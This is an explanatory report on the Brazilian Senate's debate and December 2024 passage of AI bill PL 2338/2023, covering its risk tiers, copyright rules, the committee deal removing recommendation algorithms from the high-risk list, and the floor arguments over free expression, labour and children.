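# The Brazilian Senate's Debate and Passage of the AI Bill PL 2338/2023 in December 2024

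## The bill and its path to December 2024

On 10 December 2024 the Brazilian Senate approved PL 2338/2023, a bill that regulates artificial intelligence (AI) according to the risk that each use poses to people. The text then went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, which also had to approve it before it could become law.

PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill, and Brazilians usually call this one the *marco legal da inteligência artificial*, the legal framework for AI. Brazil had no general AI statute at the time, but it had an internet law from 2014, the Marco Civil da Internet, and a data protection law from 2018, the LGPD. Covington's *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024), a law firm briefing from the eve of the vote, said the bill would be the first major digital-economy legislation since those two if Congress adopted it.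 The LGPD had given Brazil a data protection authority, the ANPD, which the Senate chose to coordinate AI regulation.

### How a Senate bill becomes law

A bill that begins in the Senate normally goes to committee first. One senator, the rapporteur, reports on the bill, rules on colleagues' amendments and writes the text that the committee votes on. If the changes are substantial, the rapporteur offers a substitute, which replaces the bill's entire wording. The full Senate then votes. If it adopts a substitute, senators may propose further amendments in a supplementary round. If nobody does, the text stands without another vote.

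Under Article 65 of the Constitution, the bill then goes to the Chamber of Deputies for review. The bill is shelved if the Chamber rejects it and goes to the president if the Chamber approves it unchanged. If the Chamber amends it, the bill returns to the Senate, which may accept the changes or restore its own wording but may not write new text. The president has fifteen working days to sign the bill or veto all or part of it, and an absolute majority in each house can override a veto.

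The December vote therefore did not bind any company or public agency. But it set the wording that the Senate could later return to, so the details of the text matter more than they might seem to in a bill that only one house has passed.

### From the jurists to the postponement of July 2024

Congress had been considering AI legislation since 2019. The Chamber passed a short bill of AI principles, PL 21/2020, in 2021. Instead of voting on it, the Senate referred the matter to the Committee of Jurists, a group of legal experts led by Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice. The committee began work in March 2022, held public hearings, studied foreign laws and delivered a draft that December. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the draft under his own name. Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Bill No. 2338 of 2023 regulating the use of Artificial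 Intelligence* dates the bill to 3 May 2023. The opening article of *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) set out to protect fundamental rights and guarantee safe and reliable systems.

On 15 August 2023 the Senate created a Temporary Internal Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CTIA), again at Pacheco's request. Carlos Viana, of the centre-right party Podemos, chaired it, and Eduardo Gomes, of former president Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, became rapporteur. The later opposition to the bill came largely from the right, including Gomes's own party.

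The CTIA had to deal with seven other bills that the Senate had joined to Pacheco's. Gomes, in *Complementação de Voto*, a revised report filed on 28 November 2024, lists them:

| Bill | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| PL 5.051/2019 | Styvenson Valentim | Principles for the use of AI |
| PL 5.691/2019 | Styvenson Valentim | A national AI policy |
| PL 21/2020 | Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy | Foundations and principles for developing and applying AI |
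| PL 872/2021 | Veneziano Vital do Rêgo | Ethical frameworks and guidelines |
| PL 3.592/2023 | Rodrigo Cunha | AI images and audio of people who have died |
| PL 210/2024 | Marcos do Val | Principles for the use of AI |
| PL 266/2024 | Not named in the report | AI that assists doctors, lawyers and judges |

Most of these bills were statements of principle. None had regulatory mechanisms as extensive as those in Pacheco's bill, and the Senate archived all seven when it approved his.

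Gomes presented a first text on 24 April 2024 and formal reports on 7 and 18 June. On 11 June, between the two reports, the Senate devoted a floor session to the subject but held no votes. Fourteen invited speakers had ten minutes each, including a federal prosecutor, officials from the finance ministry and the presidency, a software industry lobbyist, academics and a lawyer for publishers. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024), Viana told them that the CTIA had already heard nearly 70 experts and worked more than a hundred suggestions into the text. He gave everyday examples of harm, such as a bank refusing a loan because an AI system found that the applicant's relatives were behind on their debts. Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, of the council that oversees Brazil's courts, said that nobody wants a robot judge and that most AI in the courts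 only sorts cases by topic and matches them to existing precedents.

Three more hearings on the first three days of July brought the total to twelve, by Gomes's count. On 4 July he read out another revision, and the CTIA scheduled its vote for the 9th. The Senate's procedural record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), shows at least 24 new amendments between 3 and 9 July and two requests from Senator Marcos Rogério to delay both the discussion and the vote. The committee met on the 9th and postponed the matter.

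The reasons for the delay are debatable. The news site Brasil de Fato attributed the decision to Viana as chair, and in another article blamed lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), along with resistance from the right. The outlet leans left and supported regulation, and the procedural record shows only the requests and the delay. The delay at least gave industry more time and a chance to present its views when the CTIA held one more hearing on 4 September. The hearing's theme was self-regulation and good practice, and the speakers included a lawyer for the CNI and the vice-president of a technology trade association in Washington.

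### The text the Senate approved

Gomes filed new versions on 28 November, 3 December and 5 December. The Senate adopted the last of these, with Article 44 reworded on the floor. By then the bill's aims had widened. BrazilCham's *Regulatory framework for artificial intelligence passes in Brazil's Senate* (2025), a summary from a US-Brazil business chamber, lists responsible innovation and market competitiveness alongside the centrality of the human person.

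The bill covers AI systems in general but excludes private use by individuals with no economic purpose, systems used only for national defence, and services that only store or carry data. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. In November, Gomes widened the exceptions for private use and development to make clear, he said, that the law mainly regulates the use of AI.

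The bill's other rules depend on a system's level of risk, which depends on how the system is used. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) gives the example of facial recognition, which it describes as low risk when it unlocks a phone and high risk when it is used for mass surveillance in public places. The bill is stricter on the second use. It classifies real-time remote biometric identification in places open to the public as *excessive risk*, the category of prohibited uses, and allows the police to use it only in listed situations, such as a court-authorised criminal investigation, the search for a missing person or the recapture of a fugitive. Senator Mecias de Jesus tried to delete this ban, but Gomes refused, arguing that such systems produce false matches, especially against groups that are already marginalised.

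The same category includes systems built to push people into behaviour that harms their health, safety or rights, or to exploit their vulnerabilities to that end. It also covers predicting crime from a person's traits or past conduct, unfair social scoring by the state, and any system that makes it possible to produce child sexual abuse material, whatever its maker intended. Autonomous weapons are included too, which is in tension with the exemption for national defence.

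*High-risk* uses are lawful but carry the heaviest duties. They include running safety controls in water and electricity networks, screening job applicants, selecting students, and assisting judges. Five days before the floor vote, the CTIA removed recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see on online platforms, from this list in a deal that also trimmed protections for workers. Regulators may add uses by applying criteria in the bill. Gomes struck one of those criteria, large-scale deployment, arguing that most AI systems train on large volumes of data. That reasoning is weak, since the size of a training set is a poor measure of how many people a system affects.

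Under the bill, anyone affected by AI has the right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, to privacy, and to freedom from unlawful discrimination. If the system is high-risk, they may also demand an explanation of its decision, contest it and ask for a human review. Earlier drafts contained a broader "right to human determination", which Gomes merged into these additional rights, limiting it to high-risk systems. He also made the exercise of rights subject to the state of the art, meaning what is technically feasible. Companies could invoke this condition when a model's output is hard to explain.

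For high-risk systems, the bill also requires an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of how the system may affect people's rights. The company must identify foreseeable risks and benefits, estimate the likelihood and severity of harms, describe its measures against them, and repeat the assessment over the system's life. It must publish the conclusions, excluding trade secrets. Sector regulators write the detailed rules, and under the November changes the public can comment only afterwards.

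General-purpose models, which can serve many tasks, and generative models, which produce text, images or sound, have their own rules. Their developers must assess the expected risks. Heavier duties apply only to developers of models that pose *systemic risk*, a limit Gomes added in November. These developers must describe the model, document their tests and the remaining risks, and publish a summary of the training data before a commercial release.

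The Senate dropped the jurists' proposed civil liability rule, which would have made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable without proof of fault. The approved text instead applies the Consumer Defence Code to consumer cases and the Civil Code to others. Judges must reverse the burden of proof when the victim is in a weak position or when the way the system works makes proof excessively hard to obtain. This requirement may matter more in practice than the choice of code, because the defendant usually holds the system's logs.

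Regulators can impose fines of up to R$50 million per infringement or, for private companies, 2% of the group's turnover in Brazil. They can also issue a warning, publicise the offence, bar a company from regulatory test programmes, forbid it to process certain databases, or suspend the system altogether.

The bill sets up a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), in which existing agencies such as the Central Bank and the telecoms regulator Anatel keep charge of their own sectors. Gomes's April text had already proposed this hybrid model and left the executive to choose the coordinator. The data protection authority, ANPD (2024), responded by presenting itself as the most suitable body, and the approved bill gives it that role. As Brasil de Fato explained, the SIA has full powers to make rules, inspect and punish only in economic activities that have no regulator. The system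 also includes a council for cooperation among regulators and a committee of experts. This design avoids creating a new agency, but it relies on ANPD to coordinate bodies, several of which are older and richer than it is.

Gomes described the result as "pro-innovation" and contrasted it with Europe's precautionary approach. This was partly a sales pitch to reluctant colleagues. The structure of prohibited and high-risk uses still closely resembles the European Union's AI Act, and the Minas Gerais industry federation, FIEMG (2025), classed the Senate's text as a rights-based model of regulation. But the autumn edits did mostly reduce duties before a product is launched and give regulators more discretion afterwards.

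### The copyright chapter

On copyright, the bill goes further than most AI laws because it makes developers pay. They must first disclose what they used. Article 62, quoted in full in slides shown to the Câmara dos Deputados, requires a developer that has used protected content to identify it in a summary on an easily accessible website, subject to trade secret protection. Whether a songwriter could find a particular song in that summary depends on a later regulation, not yet written, that is to set the details.

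Rights holders may forbid the use of their works in developing AI systems, except where the exemption described below applies. If they do not object, companies may use the works but must still pay for them. A refusal made after training has finished does not release the company from liability for damages.

The bill requires AI agents, its term for developers, distributors and deployers, to pay rights holders whose protected content they use for mining, training or development. Rights holders may negotiate alone or collectively, and the price should reflect factors such as the company's size, how much it used the content and the effects on competition. Foreign creators who live abroad qualify only if their country gives Brazilians equivalent protection.

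The exemption covers text and data mining by scientific, research and educational institutions, museums, public archives and libraries. DataGuidance's summary of the bill, written before the vote, also listed journalism. The institution must have obtained the works lawfully, have no commercial purpose, and use no more than it needs. It does not qualify if it belongs to a for-profit company that supplies AI systems. Without that rule, a company could have its university partner collect the data and then train on it without paying.

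### One case: software that reads mammograms

If a company sells hospitals a program that marks possible tumours on breast scans, the company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. Article 14, as Junquilho (2024) reproduces it from a version of the bill from that autumn, classifies health applications that assist diagnosis as high-risk when they pose a relevant risk to people's physical and mental integrity. The program qualifies because a missed tumour can be fatal, but the hospital's appointment scheduler would not qualify.

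That earlier version required companies to do a preliminary risk assessment before launch. In November, Gomes changed the assessment from a requirement to a good practice. The mammogram company could then skip it, but this would be somewhat risky because its program would still be high-risk.

The company would then have to document the program, test it, check it for bias, such as worse performance on some groups of women, and prepare an impact assessment with the hospital, each according to its role. The health regulator, Anvisa, would set much of the detail. Senator Mara Gabrilli had asked that companies in regulated sectors report serious incidents and register their systems only once, through that regulator, and Gomes accepted part of her amendment. The patient could learn that software had analyzed her scan, ask why it had found nothing, and insist that a doctor look again.

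If the program had missed a tumour because the company never tested it properly, she could sue under the Consumer Defence Code, and the judge could require the company to prove that its product was sound. The regulator could also fine the company. The 2% limit on its Brazilian turnover of R$300 million would be R$6 million. If the two limits work together, as they do in the LGPD, the R$50 million ceiling would affect only groups with a turnover above R$2.5 billion. For a company with a single product, having the program suspended is probably a greater threat than a fine.

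## The committee deal on recommendation algorithms, 28 November to 5 December 2024

The new text Gomes brought to the CTIA on 28 November still listed recommendation algorithms as high-risk. A week later the committee approved a version that took them off the list and made it hard for regulators to put them back. The government's allies kept information integrity in parts of the bill, and both sides let the text go to the floor without a roll call.

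### Three versions in a week

The committee met for 39 minutes on 28 November. In the transcript, Senado Federal's *23ª* (2024), Gomes counts 470 days of work, 149 amendments and more than 2,000 pages of submissions. Several of his changes eased requirements for companies. He made the preliminary risk assessment voluntary for most systems, crediting an amendment by Mara Gabrilli, and dropped large-scale deployment as a criterion for high risk at the request of Izalci Lucas, a senator from his own Liberal Party.

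The same text weakened protections for workers. Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy group that backed the text overall, regretted the setbacks for workers' fundamental rights and their constitutional protection against automation in its *Nota pública sobre votação do PL 2338* (2024). Employers had the clearest interest in such cuts, and the CNI had taken its proposals directly to the Senate, but Gomes did not name it as the source when he presented the text. The labour change he described was an addition from Fabiano Contarato of the Workers' Party to encourage training programmes.

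Humberto Costa, also of the Workers' Party, went further and asked for human review of decisions that algorithms make about workers, citing app workers who are removed from the platform without learning why. On 5 December Gomes rejected three amendments on labour, including one from Costa, saying that the text already offered minimum guarantees and only guided public policy, so that the executive could develop the debate. Job applicants could still ask for human review because software that screens applicants is high-risk, but that right comes from the general rules, not the provisions on work.

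Viana gave senators until Monday 2 December to propose further amendments and set the vote for the next day. According to the procedural record of the Senado Federal, senators filed 47 amendments that Monday, 19 of them from Mecias de Jesus of the Republicans party. Three of the 47 were meant to take the platforms' systems off the high-risk list. They came from Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas and Marcos Rogério, the Liberal Party senator who had asked for a delay in July. Gomes accepted all three, at least in part, in the version he filed on 3 December.

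The committee did not vote that day and put the meeting off until the 5th, which gave the two sides two more days to negotiate. Marcos Rogério (2024), in *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, had also proposed that only specific legislation could regulate the circulation of online content where free expression was at stake, including the use of AI to moderate and recommend content. This amendment, number 157, is not in the list that Gomes accepted on 3 December but is in the list of 5 December. Rogerio Marinho, an opposition leader, later told the floor that he and Marcos Rogério had been working on the text until minutes before the committee voted.

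Gomes also narrowed the bill's ban on AI systems linked to child sexual abuse material. *In Brazil, Proposed AI Regulation Might Compromise Fight Against Child Abuse Material* (2024), a report by the Brazilian news outlet Núcleo, found that the earlier draft had prohibited any system that could enable or facilitate the production of such material. The version of 3 December prohibited only systems built for that purpose. Gomes kept this limit in the final text he read out on 5 December, and the Senate went on to approve that wording. The ban would not cover a company whose image generator can produce such material but was not built to do so.

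### The vote of 5 December

The committee took 78 minutes to discuss and approve the third version. Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), the official minutes, lists sixteen members present besides Viana. Eight senators spoke and none opposed the report. Viana said there was consensus and held a symbolic vote, so the record does not show each member's position on the deletions.

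Despite the applause at the end, the two sides still disagreed about parts of the bill. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *24ª* (2024), Rogério Carvalho of the Workers' Party described a broad agreement to vote in committee and argue about the remaining differences on the floor, which the two sides expected to do a few hours later. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, named two amendments he wanted to contest there, both Marcos Rogério's. Marcos Rogério accepted that the floor might undo some of his gains.

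### What the committee deleted and what it kept

Information integrity was a new idea in Brazilian law. The bill defines it roughly as the result of an environment that makes reliable, diverse and accurate information available and promotes free expression. Most of the bargaining was over how many parts of the bill should rely on it.

| Provision | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, item XIII | Platforms' systems for selecting, recommending and distributing content, as a high-risk use | Deleted |
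| Article 15, item XI | Risk to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process and political pluralism, as a criterion for adding high-risk uses | Deleted |
| Article 31 | Information integrity, free expression and access to information in connection with generative AI | Deleted |
| Article 2, item XV | Information integrity as a foundation of the law | Kept |
| Article 4, item XXII | Definition of information integrity | Kept |
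| Article 41 | Information integrity in the rule on reporting serious incidents | Kept |

The article and item numbers follow the list Gomes gave on the floor on 10 December. In committee, he had cited the criterion in Article 15 as item X and the rule on incidents as Article 42. The incident rule's number probably changed because deleting Article 31 moved each later article up one place.

Núcleo's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil's AI Regulation* (2024) describes the deleted item of Article 14 as covering the "curation, diffusion, recommendation, and automated distribution of content", which in practice means the algorithms of YouTube, X, TikTok and Meta's platforms. Gomes attributed the deletions in Articles 15 and 31 to the same thinking, saying that free expression was a basic premise of any democratic society and that nobody should be able to use the bill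 against it. But he rejected another of Marcos Rogério's amendments on the subject and kept the passage on serious incidents.

The three surviving passages are weaker than what was removed. A foundation helps judges and regulators interpret the law, and a definition has no effect until another article uses the term. Only the passage on incidents is attached to a concrete duty. Even so, Rafael Zanatta, the director of Data Privacy Brasil, told Núcleo that the talks had dragged on because the government insisted on keeping the concept somewhere in the bill. That was reasonable, because a later text can build on an existing definition more easily than it can restore a deleted one.

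Gomes also kept the high-risk list open to additions. The CNI and technology companies wanted regulators to act only on risks named in the law, while the Lula government wanted them to be able to add new uses. Gomes sided with the government, partly on competition grounds, because a fixed list would let a company in an unlisted sector run an equally risky system without the costs its rivals had to bear. As a concession to Mecias de Jesus, he strengthened the regulators' duty to give reasons whenever they add a use. A new Article 78 requires the SIA, the network of regulators, to study periodically whether the law needs updating.

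### A short-video feed under the two texts

Under the 28 November text, a video app's feed that chooses each new clip from what the user has watched before is a high-risk system. The company that runs it has the same general duties as the maker of the mammogram software, including testing and the algorithmic impact assessment. Users can contest the feed's choices and request a human review. These rights seem better suited to a refused loan, since it is hard to see how anyone would contest a feed that makes hundreds of choices an hour.

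Under the 5 December text, the company has none of these special duties, and the user keeps only the rights that apply to every AI system. The company is still barred from building a feed to push people into behaviour that harms their health, since that is an excessive-risk use. But a regulator would have trouble proving such a purpose without the kind of documents an impact assessment produces, which the company no longer has to write.

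The list is open, so a regulator could try to add the feed later, but two changes make this harder. The regulator can no longer rely on harm to information integrity, the democratic process or political pluralism, and would have to find another criterion in Article 15. It would also have to deal with Article 77, which Gomes inserted when he accepted Amendment 157. That clause leaves rules on AI recommendation that may affect free expression to specific legislation, and a platform would certainly argue that a regulator's decision is not legislation.

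The regulator might be able to impose a few narrow duties, such as testing a feed for racial bias, by arguing that they do not affect anyone's freedom of expression. That argument would probably fail for the feed as a whole, because Marcos Rogério wrote in his justification that he wanted to rule out regulation below the level of a statute. Congress could still pass a separate law on recommendation algorithms.

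### The argument over free expression

Marcos Rogério worried mainly about who would judge whether information was reliable. He read out the bill's language on the reliability, accuracy and consistency of information and asked who would have that power. He said the executive had already set up a kind of "ministry of truth" to judge what counts as disinformation, and he did not want the AI bill to reinforce it. He was also thinking of the Supreme Court, which was then hearing a case on the Marco Civil da Internet. In his view, only elected representatives could regulate speech online.

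The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds Brazil, allows a state to restrict expression only if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim such as public order or the protection of rights, and goes no further than necessary. In his written amendment, Marcos Rogério relied on the first condition, arguing that a regulator's rule is not a law in the required sense.

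This is a good argument against letting a regulator bring feeds under the heaviest duties on its own authority, but a much weaker one against the deleted item of Article 14, because Congress itself would have written recommendation systems into the statute. An impact assessment also does not remove posts. It could indirectly restrict speech, since a company required to reduce risks to democracy might bury contested political content as a precaution, but the bill could have addressed that danger by limiting what regulators may demand.

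Gomes's second reason was vagueness. He called the old provision excessively generic and said its technical imprecision could have unwanted effects on important sectors. He had a point, as many websites recommend content automatically and few have TikTok's reach. But vagueness is normally a reason to redraft a provision, and Gomes rejected amendments from Humberto Costa and Mecias de Jesus, who had each proposed to keep or alter the item. He also rejected a narrower amendment from Rogério Carvalho about large-scale distribution of content to children, saying the bill already protected minors through its ban on abuse material. That did not address Carvalho's proposal, which dealt with what platforms show to children, not with images of abuse.

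Costa told the committee that the opposition had invented a disagreement. He said the bill was about companies whose systems produce information, not people who spread fake news, and that someone who asks an AI system for an article should be able to trust what it contains. Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders similarly told Núcleo that information integrity meant more reliable systems and was not a tool for making platforms moderate individual posts. Data Privacy Brasil defended the whole 28 November text, saying it balanced innovation with fundamental rights and kept the risk-based approach intact.

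Costa's distinction fits a chatbot well but a feed less well, because a feed produces no content and only spreads what others have made. His allies also did not stick to the distinction. Randolfe Rodrigues praised information integrity as a way to fight deepfakes and the spread of lies. Just before calling the vote, Viana said that only people who manipulate false news fail to defend information integrity. Anyone who feared that the term would stretch to cover political speech could have quoted either of them. Zanatta conceded that even specialists did not all understand the concept the same way.

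The opposition, then, had the better argument about the term "information integrity". That doesn't mean recommendation systems should be exempt from the high-risk rules, because the bill could have listed them for other reasons, such as their effects on children.

### The lobbying

Companies and industry groups lobbied over the bill. Brasil de Fato reported resistance from the CNI, Google and Meta before the 3 December meeting. The development ministry confirmed to Núcleo that the CNI had brought its suggestions to the ministry and the Senate, and added that the Senate had not fully accepted them. Data Privacy Brasil warned on 3 December that traditional industry and Big Tech were trying to weaken the text, including by removing the copyright chapter.

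Well before that, in March 2024, senators met executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a trip to Washington, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*. Two of the senators then filed dozens of amendments to weaken the bill, some in identical language. On 5 December, Chico Rodrigues told the committee about what was probably the same trip, with Marcos Pontes, Sergio Moro, Esperidião Amin and Jorge Seif, but he mentioned only debates with American authorities.

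It is harder to establish whether lobbying caused the deletion. Reporters Without Borders blamed pressure from technology companies and far-right parties. Anonymous sources who had taken part in or watched the revision told Núcleo that the companies and their allies fought the restrictions because these could affect recommendation algorithms. Some called Marcos Rogério a spokesman for Big Tech on the committee. Others said it was "common knowledge" that technology companies draft amendments for senators. The Senate refused Núcleo's request for the names of outside visitors to its sessions of 3 to 5 December, citing the data protection law.

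None of this proves that a company wrote the amendments that removed the algorithms. Marcos Rogério's politics would explain his position even without lobbying by Google, since much of the Brazilian right already saw platform regulation as censorship. Industry also lost on several points. Gomes kept the list open, kept the copyright chapter and rejected an amendment that would have given employers' confederations seats in the SIA. Artists were lobbying too, and quite openly. Randolfe read the committee a list of supporters of the copyright rules that included Caetano Veloso, Gilberto Gil and Fernanda Torres.

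The most likely explanation is that the platforms' interests matched the right's convictions on this issue, and that Gomes needed the right's votes. The platforms had no such allies on copyright. Even Marcos Rogério said he agreed with the substance of that chapter and only wanted it in a different law. On 5 December Gomes thanked the CNI for its "convergence" with the text, along with the Rights in Network Coalition, a group of digital rights organisations, but this does not show that the coalition welcomed the deletion.

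### The floor session of 5 December

Pacheco wanted the full Senate to vote the same day. The committee had finished at 11.30, and its members had already approved two requests for urgency, a procedure that speeds a bill to the floor. But most senators did not sit on the committee and had not seen the new text.

The transcript, Senado Federal's *174ª Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária* (2024), shows objections from several parties. Plínio Valério complained that 51 senators present were too few for a decision affecting millions of people. Jorge Seif said he needed to read the changes before voting on them. Eduardo Girão, of the right-wing party Novo, asked for two more weeks and warned of censorship and a regulatory "superagency". Esperidião Amin, who brought sixteen amendments, supported urgency but wanted a debate that would at least clear up doubts. Damares Alves, a conservative, wanted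 to move quickly for the sake of children, and mentioned a boy who had killed himself after conversations with an AI system.

Randolfe Rodrigues lost patience with the calls for delay. He said that every senator had known about the bill and the committee, and that the calls looked like cover for opposing any regulation. As a compromise, Pacheco proposed that the Senate approve urgency for the bill that day and take it up the following Tuesday.

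Rogério Carvalho used this opportunity to raise recommendation algorithms again. He asked Gomes to classify as high-risk the large-scale distribution, prioritisation or amplification of content by internet services that attract children or affect their fundamental rights. He presented the proposal as an answer to Damares Alves and Magno Malta, two conservatives who had just spoken about protecting children. It was close to the amendment Gomes had rejected that morning, and Gomes did not adopt it. Costa filed three amendments the same day to restore deleted passages.

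Gomes said on the Senate floor that both camps were sufficiently annoyed, which he took as a sign that the text was balanced. He also said that 70% of the colleagues who had shared news about the bill or questioned him since the day before had got it wrong. Marinho promised the opposition a technical note on what had changed.

The Senate then approved urgency by symbolic vote. Girão had his dissent recorded and asked to move the vote on the bill from Tuesday 10 December to Wednesday, citing a rule that a bill under this form of urgency waits for the second ordinary session after the request passes. Pacheco replied that senators often set the rule aside by agreement, sometimes for bills that Girão favoured, and the vote stayed on Tuesday.

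## The floor debate and vote of 10 December 2024

The bill came up late in the Tuesday session, after votes on ambassadors and an energy bill. Before Gomes presented his report, Eduardo Girão asked the Senate to delay the vote by a week and hold another thematic session, like the one in June, on the following Monday.

Girão wanted eleven organisations to speak, according to the transcript, Senado Federal's *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária* (2024). They included the CNI, trade associations for software, data centres, AI and online commerce, and two agribusiness groups. He called for a broad, unrestricted debate, but his list included no artists, unions or digital rights groups.

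Pacheco refused. He said the Committee of Jurists had held twelve public hearings and the CTIA fourteen, and he reminded Girão that the Senate had held a thematic session on 11 June. He had also moved the vote from 5 December to give senators time to read the text. Gomes added that the CNI and other associations had spoken to the committee at least five times and could speak again while the bill was in the Chamber.

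Pacheco was right that industry had been given plenty of chances to speak. Girão's complaint about haste was stronger, because the June session covered an older text and most senators had only five days with the new one. His complaint grew stronger during the debate, when Gomes agreed to changes that nobody had seen in writing, though eleven more speakers would not have solved that problem.

### Gomes's report on the amendments

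Senators had filed 45 amendments since the committee's vote, numbered 200 to 244. Esperidião Amin wrote 30 of them and withdrew 14 the day before the session. Gomes recommended that the Senate reject the other 31. These were the most important:

| Amendment | Author | Aim | Gomes's reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 229 | Esperidião Amin; Carlos Portinho | Change or delete copyright rules | The committee had already balanced the interests involved |
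| 201 | Esperidião Amin | Remove information integrity from the bill | The committee had decided which references to keep |
| 216 | Humberto Costa | Human review when automated systems discipline or dismiss workers | The bill offers minimum guarantees, and the executive should develop the policy |
| 217 | Humberto Costa | Put platforms' systems back on the high-risk list | The wording was too generic and could affect free expression |
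| 218 | Humberto Costa | Restore the deleted passages on information integrity | The committee had decided to remove them |
| 240 and 243 | Damares Alves; Rogério Carvalho and others | Address AI risks to children and explicit content made without consent | The articles on prohibited and high-risk systems cover the subject |
| 241 | Mecias de Jesus | Limit the duties on general-purpose and generative AI to high-risk systems | The text already targets systemic risk |

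Gomes mostly defended the deal of 5 December. He gave the same answer to Amin, who wanted less about information integrity in the bill, and to Costa, who wanted more. He also corrected the committee's record so that two of the amendments that led to the deletions, from Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas, counted as accepted in full. His approach was a sensible way to hold a coalition together, but it did not answer Costa's arguments.

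Gomes had a better case on general-purpose AI. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every way customers will use it. Under Amendment 241, a hospital that used such a model for diagnosis might have had duties while the model's developer had none. A test based on systemic risk instead applies to the model itself.

In Amendment 222, Mecias de Jesus had also proposed that a company should not take on a new role under the law merely because it changed a system's purpose. Gomes replied that a new purpose can change the level of risk by itself. If an employer takes software built to sort customer letters and uses it to rank job applicants, for example, the code may be the same but the possible harm is much greater.

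Some of Amin's proposals would have greatly weakened the bill. Amendment 230 would have deleted the whole chapter on the rights of people affected by AI, and Amendment 235 would have replaced the bill with a text of 16 articles. Amendment 231 would have exempted systems that companies use only in internal processes. Gomes objected that every AI system affects some human being, at least indirectly. His claim is too broad, but a bad internal system can still harm a company's staff.

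Gomes was less careful in responding to Alessandro Vieira's amendment on child abuse material. He said the bill already banned AI that makes such material possible, but since 3 December the ban had covered only systems built for that purpose.

### Censorship, data and investment

Girão then said he would vote against the bill because its high-risk category was vague enough to let the government intervene in online content, which he called possible "disguised censorship". He also cited a poll in which 61% of Brazilians said they feared speaking on social media. However, the committee had already removed platforms' systems from the high-risk category, and Girão did not explain which remaining article would give the government that power.

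Viana replied that nothing in the bill threatened free expression. He said people could keep posting their opinions and the duties fell on those who create AI. He also told the Senate that he had agreed with the opposition when the bill seemed likely to regulate social networks, and had suspended a committee meeting so that Gomes could remove the disputed points. He did not say which meeting, but the committee had postponed votes on 9 July and 3 December. His account helps explain why the government's allies lost on recommendation algorithms, since he chaired the committee and opposed them on that point.

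Viana then undercut his reassurance by asking why the law could not oblige AI developers to make systems that automatically remove offensive content, or content that encourages a teenager to commit suicide. Few people would object to removing the second kind, but Girão feared exactly this kind of duty to remove whatever is "offensive". Viana did not cite an article that imposes such a duty, and his narrower claim that the bill does not set rules for what people may post still stands.

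Girão also attacked the bill on economic grounds. Citing unnamed experts, he called it one of the most backward AI frameworks in the world. He said start-ups would face a bureaucratic labyrinth and investors would choose countries with friendlier laws. He objected to the duty to identify training content as unworkable. He also said the bill prohibited mining public data, and argued that this kind of research had advanced medicine.

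Girão overstated his example, because the bill has no general ban on data mining. Its research exemption would let a university laboratory looking for a new drug mine journal articles it had obtained lawfully. A pharmaceutical company might have to pay for the same articles, so his example is partly valid for commercial research.

After the vote, Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut who had been the CTIA's vice-chair, made a more careful version of the economic argument. He said that large multinational technology companies can move their operations when one country restricts them, but small Brazilian firms have fewer options and would suffer most if the law classified harmless uses as high-risk. He also feared that strict copyright rules would push developers to train on foreign data, leaving Brazil with systems poorly adapted to local use. He suggested letting each author choose whether to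 offer a work for training free of charge.

Izalci Lucas had a related worry, that companies might have to pay retroactively for works they had already used. He and Pontes still welcomed the bill. Neither they nor Girão gave figures for the investment Brazil might lose, and it is hard to tell from the debate whether the loss would be large.

### Workers and the rejected right to human review

The Workers' Party had called for labour protections before the Senate took up the bill. In a speech earlier that afternoon, Teresa Leitão recalled the attack of 8 January 2023, when a crowd stormed the buildings of Congress, the presidency and the Supreme Court. She said the organisers had used false news and mass messaging, and that AI was capable of much more. She doubted that the bill's controls would be enough to prevent a similar attack.

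Leitão also asked colleagues to include rules guaranteeing human supervision when automated systems punish or dismiss workers. She wanted measures against mass dismissals too. Costa's Amendment 216 would have provided for the human review, but Gomes recommended rejecting it, repeating his argument from committee.

Costa took the defeat calmly. He told the Senate that he would have liked a right to human review in hiring and especially in dismissals, arguing that machines are fallible and should not decide a person's future. He would also have liked social networks on the high-risk list. But he called the bill the best the Senate could produce at that moment and said he would vote for it.

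A few speeches later, Eliziane Gama, a supporter of the bill, praised it for requiring human review whenever technology altered a worker's rights. That was wrong, or at least much too broad, because the bill's right to human review covers only high-risk systems and there is no separate guarantee for automated discipline and dismissal. Gomes had rejected Costa's request for that guarantee in the report that Gama was praising.

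### The amendment on children

The amendment on children had support from both left and right. Rogério Carvalho had made a proposal on services that attract children on 5 December, and on the 10th he followed it with Amendment 243, which Damares Alves and other senators signed. He told the Senate that the easiest thing in politics is to separate people, and that senators with different ideologies could agree if they had a concrete subject to discuss.

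Gomes and the party leaders still rejected the amendment. Damares Alves said its supporters had come under heavy pressure that day, without saying from whom, and insisted they had wanted to protect children, not to limit anyone's freedom. She was sad about the result but accepted it, because the Senate had already sent the Chamber a separate bill on children's safety online, PL 2628/2022. She thought deputies could adjust both bills.

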